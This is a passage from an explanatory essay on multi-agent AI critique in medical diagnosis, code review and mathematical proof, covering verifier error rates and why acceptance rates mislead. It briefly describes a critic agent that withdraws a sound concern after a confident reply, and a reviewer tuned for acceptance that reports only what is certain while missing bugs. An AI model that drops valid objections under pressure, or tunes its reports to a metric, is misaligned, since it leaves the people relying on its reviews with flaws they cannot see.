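A case from the *Science* study looks more like a challenger's work. A patient had been falling and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. The panel linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, suspected scurvy and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C. 字母榜 explains that a challenger could help in such a case by pointing out that a diagnosis that accounts for the weak legs does not account for the gums, but this is a hypothetical example, not a record of what Dr. Challenger wrote.

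The model alone and the panel also had different instructions, which is another reason for caution. The prompt for the model alone included instructions to order tests and ask questions until it could make a diagnosis, and most of the remaining lines explained the format. It did not include instructions to rank several conditions, look for contradictory findings or choose tests that would distinguish between the leading diagnoses, all of which the panel's roles did. A single instance given the same advice in one long prompt might recover part of the gain.

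The choice of cases probably also makes a devil's advocate look more useful than it would be in ordinary practice. When a journal picks cases for their difficulty, the obvious diagnosis is often wrong, so a role that argues against it will often be right. In an ordinary clinic the obvious diagnosis is usually correct, and the same objections would lead to unnecessary tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, and that they could not measure false positives.

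*Tree-of-Reasoning* (2025) does report an ablation of the roles in another medical system. Laboratory, radiology and pathology doctors each read their own type of data, and an outpatient doctor takes over the data of any colleague who is removed. Removing all three specialists gave the lowest F1 score of any combination, 46.63%, although the outpatient doctor still had all the data. Dividing a large file among several readers therefore seems to help. This benefit comes from having several investigators and does not depend on them criticising one another.

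Microsoft's next test will involve real patients. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers will work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, to test whether the system can help decide who in the emergency waiting room needs care first. Patients will also receive their usual care, so the researchers can compare the system's conclusions with those of doctors who assessed the same people. The trial could finally measure false alarms. To measure Dr. Challenger's effect, it would also need a group of patients assessed by the other four panel members alone.

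### Code review and the acceptance rate

Software teams already use challengers every day. In March 2026 Anthropic released a review service for Claude Code in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request in parallel. Further checks filter out false positives, and a person still decides whether to accept the change. Anthropic reported that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

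A figure like this is easy to collect, since developers respond to review comments anyway. It measures how many of the flags are false, and says nothing about the bugs that the reviewer missed. Suppose two reviewers read the same code, which contains 200 bugs:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings posted | 50 | 200 |
| Findings that developers accept | 49 | 150 |
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 75% |
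| Bugs missed | 151 | 50 |

Reviewer A scores much better on acceptance but misses three times as many bugs. A team that chose its reviewer by acceptance, or adjusted a prompt to increase it, would end up with a reviewer that reports only what is certain.

Filtering findings can make the problem worse without anyone noticing. Discarding a false finding raises the acceptance rate, but discarding a real bug that the first agent described badly doesn't lower it, because developers never see the finding. In Qiu and Gill's pull-request experiment, for example, the critic withdrew a sound concern after a confident reply.

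Acceptance can also overstate how many findings are right. A developer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it as incorrect, or may be in a hurry and accept a harmless change without checking whether the fault was real. Anthropic's figure is still good evidence that false alarms are not a serious nuisance for its engineers.

A team can estimate how many bugs the reviewer missed by tracing each fault that later causes trouble back to the pull request that introduced it and checking whether the reviewer flagged it. This gives only a minimum, since some bugs are never discovered. The team can also plant known bugs in a sample of changes and measure the share the reviewer catches, but planted bugs tend to be easier to find than natural ones.

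### An olympiad pipeline

Misses are easier to see in mathematics, because experts can grade every proof a system submits. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both author and verifier on the six problems of that year's olympiad. The author writes a solution and improves it once. The verifier then checks it step by step and reports critical errors, which break the proof, and gaps in justification, where a claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. The author revises the solution, and the verifier checks it again. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes verification five times in a row.

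With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and only the best-looking one was submitted, each earned less than 40% of the points. This baseline is harder to beat than the single run in the diagnostic study, although it does not match the pipeline's compute exactly. The result also supports the explanation that criticism helps because it lets the instance that wrote a nearly correct proof repair the faulty step, whereas selection can only choose among proofs already written.

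Requiring a proof to pass five times in a row suits this task. In the test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected about 21% of valid proofs and accepted about 27% of invalid ones. If its errors were independent across runs, an invalid proof would pass all five checks only about once in 700 attempts. A valid proof would pass all five on its first submission about 31% of the time, but the author can add detail to a wrongly rejected proof and submit it again.

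The calculation is far too optimistic about invalid proofs, since a flaw that the verifier never notices will pass all five runs.

### What slips through on open problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a similar structure, with a generator, a verifier and a reviser that all run on versions of Gemini. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) describes its use on 700 questions listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For most of them, the system returned no answer that passed its own verifier. Human experts could grade about 200 of the answers it returned, and roughly two thirds were fundamentally wrong. Many of the rest were technically correct but relied on a reading of the question that Erdős clearly had not intended. Only 13 solved the problem as he meant it.

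Even if a verifier does well on olympiad problems, most of the proofs it accepts here can still be wrong, because so few of the candidates are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 60% of the candidates are correct, as they might be on problems the model can often solve, then 92% of the accepted proofs are correct. If only 5% of the candidates are correct, that share falls to 30% with the same verifier.

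The verifier cut the number of answers the mathematicians had to read from 700 to about 200, but its approval was not a reason to believe an answer. The misread questions are a different kind of failure. If a problem is loosely worded and the generator interprets it in a way that makes it trivial, a verifier on the same model will tend to interpret it the same way and find nothing wrong with the proof. A mathematician who knows why Erdős asked the question would see at once that he can't have meant the trivial version.

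### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest teams of agents so far have worked on formal proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer can check from end to end. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it, and that a later team of 1,000, running an early Fable 5.2 model, produced the formal proof again using a shared database and general-purpose tools. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the formalization took 30 hours in prerelease testing.

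The theorem's proof is long and difficult, and these teams show that many instances of one model can complete a very large project without their errors accumulating. But the proof checker, not another instance, determines whether a step is valid. An agent that reviews other agents' work can save time by spotting a hopeless approach early. Its review doesn't make the finished proof more certain, because the checker would reject any false step the agent missed.

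Translation from ordinary language, the weak point that remained in KAPPA, is also much less of a problem here. Fermat's theorem fits on one line and uses only addition, powers and whole numbers, so a person can check the final statement in a minute. Even if the agents misunderstood something along the way, the checker would reject any proof that didn't establish that statement.

The later run doesn't show how much the extra agents helped, because that team also had a newer model and a theorem already known to be within reach.
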